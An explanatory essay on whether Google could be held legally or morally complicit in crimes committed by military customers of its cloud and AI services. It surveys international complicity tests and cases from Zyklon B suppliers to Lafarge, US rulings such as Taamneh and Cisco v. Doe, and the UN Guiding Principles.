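The most recent figures come from *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. The questions about military work cover the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, 61 of them in Canada and 29 in the United States. Of these, 48% had no concern about the military using their labour, and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Among men, 58% had no concern, compared with 30% of other respondents.

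Objecting did not always stop people from applying. The survey also covered privacy and the environment. Across all its issues, only 55% of respondents who had applied to a company involved in an issue that concerned them said that learning more made them less likely to apply there. On average, respondents ranked pay first and ethics last among six considerations in choosing a job. Some made the replaceability argument themselves, saying that the company would hire somebody else. Others said that whether they would apply depended on the project, and one said that a company's cloud services for the military would not deter them.

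The sample is small, and Abdalla and colleagues recruited it through university departments and online forums, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the profession. They suggest that Google could fill most junior posts. If 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and 30% of the applicants refuse military work, Google still has 700 candidates. But if only five specialists can do a job, losing one or two of them could delay a project for months.

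Although 30% of respondents were concerned about military use of their work, they estimated that only 17% of their field felt the same. People who object may therefore expect to be replaced by colleagues who in fact object too. If they all stay for that reason, the work gets done, which seems to confirm that everyone is replaceable.

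## When does the law hold a supplier liable for a customer's crimes?

Courts have tried suppliers for their customers' crimes since 1946. A British military court hanged two men for selling poison gas to concentration camps, and a Dutch court jailed a man for selling Iraq an ingredient for mustard gas. American judges have dismissed most similar lawsuits against technology companies. The results depend on what the supplier knew or intended, and on whether any court can hear the victims' claims.

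### Knowing about a crime and wanting it

International criminal law has two competing tests for the state of mind that makes someone guilty of helping with a crime. Under the knowledge test, it is enough that they know their actions assist the crime. Under the purpose test, they must also aim to make the crime easier.

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used the knowledge test. According to Case Matrix Network, a legal database, a suspect had to know the "essential elements" of the crime and that his actions would assist it, but he did not have to share the perpetrator's intention. His help also had to have a substantial effect. He did not need to know the details. It was enough that he knew soldiers would probably commit one of several crimes and they committed one of them.

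The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), uses the purpose test. It covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Suppose a dealer who wants only money sells rifles to a militia that he knows will shoot its prisoners. He is guilty under the knowledge test but not under the purpose test. If he gives the militia a discount because he wants the prisoners dead, he is guilty under both.

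Rethinking SLIC's *An arms trade case at the International Criminal Court* argues that lawyers overrate the protection the purpose test gives companies, which rarely want their customers to commit crimes, because another clause of the same article requires less. That clause covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime", according to the text in University of Nottingham's *Common purpose*. A prosecutor could charge an arms executive under it without showing that the executive wanted anyone to die, but would still have to show that the group intended the crime. That would be hard if an army killed civilians through carelessness.

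The ICC's judges have mostly read the purpose test literally. But in a witness-tampering case, one trial chamber held that helpers need only intend their own act of assistance and know of the crime itself. *Rethinking SLIC* objects that this makes the word "purpose" redundant, because anyone who ships weapons does so intentionally.

The ICC can try people but not companies. In December 2025 its prosecutors published a policy on crimes committed with the help of computers, and GMA Network reports that they are prepared to pursue "both the perpetrators and the facilitators". The policy did not change either mental test.

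### Two men who sold poison

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that distributed Zyklon B east of the Elbe. Zyklon B was a cyanide gas for killing lice and other pests. The firm did not make the gas, and much of what it sold was used for ordinary fumigation. It also supplied Auschwitz, where the SS used the gas to murder people. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn.

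The prosecution had to prove that the SS had killed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. The last point decided the case. Emil Sehm, the firm's former bookkeeper, testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described advising officials to kill Jews with the gas. Nobody produced such evidence against Weinbacher, but he ran the business while Tesch travelled. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, invited it to ask why such competent businessmen were so reluctant to admit knowing how much gas went to Auschwitz. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged.

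Drosihn was acquitted. The judge advocate had told the court that, whatever Drosihn knew, he could not be guilty unless he could influence or prevent the deliveries. On that reasoning, an engineer who learns what a customer is doing but has no say over the contract is not criminally liable, while the executives who sign it may be.

In the 1980s, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in the textile industry and as an ingredient of mustard gas. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranians and its own Kurdish citizens. Van Anraat said he had believed the chemical was for textiles. The Dutch courts found that he knew it would become mustard gas and that Iraq, which was at war, could be expected to use the gas.

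In 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. The appeal court raised this to 17 in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it to 16 and a half in 2009 because the proceedings had taken so long. The appeal judges held it against him that he kept selling after many other suppliers had stopped. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds.

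Both men sold products with civilian uses, but that was no defense once the court found that the seller knew about the criminal use. The goods in those deliveries were mainly for the customers' crimes, though, so a language model that an army uses mostly for paperwork is a harder case.

### When the customer also fights lawfully

The tribunals have disagreed about when a supplier is liable for crimes an army commits during a war. In 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the former head of the Yugoslav army, who had sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serb army. They reasoned that the Bosnian Serbs were fighting a war as well as committing crimes, and that such distant help was criminal only if he had specifically directed it at the crimes. The same year, the appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected that requirement and upheld a 50-year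 sentence for Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had armed rebels there. The Yugoslavia tribunal abandoned the requirement in 2014.

If the Perišić rule had survived, general military suppliers would almost never be liable. Without it, they are liable only if they know of the crimes and their help has a substantial effect on those crimes. This standard is still demanding, since helping an army is not the same as helping with a particular massacre.

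The case against the French cement company Lafarge concerns payments it made rather than cement it sold. Lafarge paid armed groups in Syria, including Islamic State, to keep a factory running in 2013 and 2014. In 2021 France's highest criminal court restored a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity, which a lower court had thrown out. According to Eurojust's *National Jurisprudence summary*, the court reasoned that knowingly paying millions of dollars to an organisation "whose purpose is purely criminal" is enough for complicity, and that a commercial motive is no defence. The court allowed the charge to proceed again in January 2024, according to ECCHR (2025), a human rights group that helped to bring the case.

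On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge, four of its former executives and four other people of financing terrorism. The payments totalled €5,593,897, according to Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *16e chambre correctionnelle* (2026). The judges acknowledged that none of the defendants shared the ideology of the groups that received the money, but under the law, knowing where the money was going was enough. Lafarge said it had been the victim of extortion. The judges answered that its emails showed no extortion and, according to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), that it could have closed the factory when the demands began.

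The court sentenced Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, to six years in prison. An appeal court released him and his former deputy under judicial supervision on 26 May, pending a new trial (Cour d'appel de Paris' *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026)). By 3 December all those convicted had appealed, and investigators were still examining the more serious charge of complicity in crimes against humanity, according to IHRB's *The Lafarge case* (2026).

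Lafarge's case differs from that of a company that sells to a state, because French judges could call Islamic State purely criminal. That description would not fit the Pentagon or an Israeli ministry that also runs hospitals. But the rule that a profit motive is no excuse would apply to any supplier.

A Swedish trial is closer to Google's situation because the alleged perpetrators are a government's forces. Prosecutors charged Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former leaders of the oil company Lundin, with complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. They say the two men asked the government to put its army in charge of security around the company's exploration sites, knowing that the army would have to take the land by force. Both men deny the charges. The trial ran from September 2023 to 28 May 2026, and the court expects to give judgment on 17 February 2027 (Stockholms tingsrätt's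 *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026)).

### Google's victory in the American courts

Google has already defended itself against a claim that it aided violence. In 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an American anti-terrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money, but recommended its posts to users and failed to remove the group. They also said that Google had shared advertising revenue with the group through YouTube.

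In May 2023, in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the ISIS attack that killed their relative. The companies had not given ISIS any special treatment, and the family had not connected the companies' services to the attack. The court compared the platforms to mobile phones and email, which criminals also use. The complaint was so vague about the advertising revenue Google allegedly shared with ISIS that the amount might have been as little as $50.

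The court's test was whether a defendant had consciously and culpably taken part in the wrong. The more a company helps, the less proof of its knowledge may be needed, and vice versa. The court said a company could be liable for providing a routine service in an unusual way or selling unusually dangerous goods. Its example was a mail-order drug company that had sold a small-town doctor enormous quantities of morphine decades earlier. In 2025 the court applied the same reasoning to gun makers and unanimously dismissed Mexico's claim that they had aided the dealers who armed its drug cartels.

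*Taamneh* gives much less protection to a company that negotiates a contract with a single army than to one that offers the same service to everyone. But the anti-terrorism law concerns attacks by designated terrorist organisations, so victims of American or Israeli forces could not sue under it anyway.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The plaintiffs in *Cisco v. Doe* accused a technology company of much closer involvement. They belong to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, or are relatives of members who disappeared. They said that Cisco had designed the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that identified Falun Gong members online so that the police could arrest and torture them. Chinese engineers could not build it, so officials invited American companies to bid. Cisco allegedly advertised the system in brochures as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle,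 against the movement, and its engineers in California allegedly kept upgrading the system.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor sets out these allegations in her dissent. Cisco won on a motion to dismiss, when judges assume the complaint is true and ask whether the law would allow a claim, so no court heard the evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Cisco in court, maintains in *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Rejects Expansion of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2026) that American export rules allowed the sales.

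The plaintiffs relied on two laws. The first, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for wrongs that violate international law. On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* that judges may not create new rights to sue under this law. At most, three old claims remain, for piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Since nobody can sue for torture under this law, nobody can sue for aiding torture either.

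The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" another person to torture under the authority of a foreign state. One plaintiff had sued two Cisco executives under it. The court held, eight to one, that the act does not cover people who only help others commit torture. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan, who had dissented on the older law, agreed with this result but not with all of the majority's reasoning.

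Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued for the majority that the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress. She added that judges who hear such cases interfere in foreign policy, because they must decide whether another government committed atrocities. Justice Sotomayor replied that Congress and the president had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. The majority did not find that Cisco had behaved properly, or that helping a government torture people is lawful. According to the dissenters, Cisco did not dispute before the Court that international law recognises liability for aiding such crimes.

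David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who had supported the plaintiffs, argues in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) that the ruling makes it harder to hold American companies responsible for abuses abroad. Defence lawyers agree, but Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* that victims can still sue under a law against human trafficking, American state law or foreign law. In 2024 a Florida jury, applying Colombian law, held the banana company Chiquita liable for killings by paramilitaries it had paid and awarded the victims' families $38.3 million.

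The ruling may also help contractors who work inside military operations. In 2024 a jury ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, to pay $42 million to three former prisoners. CACI (2026) told an appeals court in July that *Cisco* bars their claims too.

Companies that supply armies have further defences. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor is generally not liable for a design fault in military equipment if the government approved precise specifications and the contractor warned it of known dangers. In 2007 an appeal court dismissed a lawsuit against Caterpillar by the family of Rachel Corrie, an American activist whom an Israeli army bulldozer had killed in Gaza. The American government had paid for the bulldozers, so the judges thought they could not decide the case without judging American foreign policy.

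### What the UN expects of companies

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a higher standard for companies than the courts do. They are not binding law, but Google says it upholds them. They divide a company's involvement in harm into three kinds.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | A factory exposes its own workers to poison | Stop, and help to put the harm right |
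| Contributing | A retailer changes its orders so late that its supplier has to force staff to work overtime | Stop its contribution, use its influence to reduce the remaining harm, and help to put it right |
| Directly linked | A supplier secretly passes the retailer's embroidery to child workers, against the contract | Use its influence to prevent the harm, seek more influence if it has too little, and consider leaving |

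The UN human rights office uses the two retail examples in its own guidance. A company that is only linked to harm does not have to compensate the victims, though it may choose to. Before ending a business relationship, it should consider how severe the harm is, how important the relationship is and whether ending it would make things worse for the people affected.

A company can also move from one category to another. In 2017 advice about banks, the office said that whether a company contributes to a harm or is only linked to it depends on how far the company enabled the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and what it did to prevent it. A bank that learns of abuses by a client and does nothing may come to contribute to them. Microsoft acted roughly in line with the principles when it cut off the Israeli unit that was storing intercepted calls.

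The principles also require companies to keep checking for harm throughout a contract. An assessment before the sale, such as the one Google commissioned for Project Nimbus, meets only part of that duty. A supplier that agrees never to restrict or suspend its service also gives up most of the influence it is supposed to use.

### The Albanese report

Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, applied these standards to dozens of companies in *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, which she presented to the Human Rights Council in July 2025. She wrote that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Amazon gave Israel almost government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology, and that the Nimbus companies helped when the Israeli military's own cloud became overloaded in October 2023.

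Her legal argument starts from the International Court of Justice's January 2024 order that Israel prevent acts of genocide in Gaza and its July 2024 advisory opinion that the occupation was unlawful. She concluded that companies could no longer meet their duties by checking their contracts more carefully and should withdraw. She also called on the ICC and national courts to investigate companies and their executives.

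Israel called the report groundless and an abuse of her office. Within a week of her presentation, the United States imposed sanctions on her, partly because she had written to American companies accusing them of crimes. According to The Washington Post, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff on an internal forum that using the word "genocide" about Gaza was deeply offensive to many Jewish people, and called the UN transparently antisemitic.

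These replies dispute her motives and her description of the war but do not address what Google sold. Special rapporteurs are independent experts, so her findings do not bind the UN or any court. A separate UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies, and the International Court of Justice has not yet ruled. Even without a finding of genocide, helping with war crimes would be serious enough to sustain the charge against Google.

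A better objection to her report is that it treats bulldozer makers, banks, universities and cloud companies as parts of one economy, and seldom examines what each knew or which crime its product assisted. Its evidence that Israel had access to Google's services is good, but access alone does not prove complicity in a crime. The report gives a court reasons to investigate Alphabet, but not enough evidence to convict anyone.

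### Google's contracts under each test

| Test | Project Maven | Project Nimbus | Gemini on classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that one's help assists a crime | Google knew the use, but nobody has identified a crime | Google foresaw abuses, but nobody has tied its services to a particular crime | No known use in a crime |
| Acting in order to assist a crime | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
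| Claims by foreign victims in US courts | Mostly barred | Mostly barred | Mostly barred |
| UN Guiding Principles | Contributing, if the software led to an unlawful strike | Linked to any abuse that used its services, and possibly contributing | Linked or contributing, if an abuse occurs |

Nimbus exposes Google to the most legal risk. To convict an executive under the knowledge test, a prosecutor would have to prove that an Israeli unit committed a crime, that Google's services had a substantial effect on it, and that the executive knew. Evidence of a substantial effect is missing because no outsider has established which units use the cloud or what they use it for. The internal warnings of 2021 would help show knowledge, but a warning that customers might violate human rights doesn't prove that the executive knew they were doing so.

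Google's security-cleared staff in Israel make a prosecution even harder. Like Drosihn, they have no power over the contract, whatever they know, and the executives who do have that power can say nobody was allowed to tell them. A court could infer the executives' knowledge from other facts, as the British court did with Weinbacher, but it would need stronger evidence than is public.

The ICC could in principle hear such a case, since it claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza regardless of who commits them. But its 2024 arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister and former defence minister centre on starvation and the denial of aid, and no evidence connects Google's software with either. Iran and the United States are not members, so the ICC cannot ordinarily try anyone for the school strike in Minab, and no evidence connects Google with that strike.

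If Gemini contributed to an unlawful American strike, the victims would have almost no legal recourse. The Torture Victim Protection Act covers only abuses committed under a foreign state's authority, and *Cisco* rules out claims under the older Alien Tort Statute. Suing the government would probably fail too, because it has kept its immunity for what its forces do in combat.

### Lawful is not the same as blameless

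Some of these obstacles have nothing to do with what a supplier did, so they don't affect its moral responsibility. The court decided *Cisco* on separation-of-powers grounds and would have ruled the same way if the company had confessed. If Congress had passed a law allowing such claims the day before the ruling, the plaintiffs could have gone to trial, but Cisco would have been no more or less responsible for what it did.

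Other obstacles exist because punishment is serious. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because a mistake can send an innocent person to prison. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that an executive knew a customer was using her company's software to commit crimes, a court should acquit her. Her shareholders, employees and customers may still reasonably think she owes them an explanation, and they would be foolish to approve the next contract on the same terms.

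The law also needs clear rules, so that a company knows in advance what it may sell. That is a good reason not to punish Google for a contract that broke no rule, and Google could fairly object to being called a criminal for signing one. But moral judgement can consider things that criminal law deliberately leaves out, such as carelessness about an obvious risk, or a decision to give up the means of finding out how a customer uses its product. These can be enough for blame on the accounts of complicity that philosophers defend.

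A legal accusation doesn't always show that a company acted immorally. A company that broke an embargo to get medicine into a besieged city might be legally guilty and still deserve admiration. If a court rules against two former Lundin leaders in February, the judgment would establish what they knew about one army, but a critic of Google would still have to show what Google's managers knew about their military customers.
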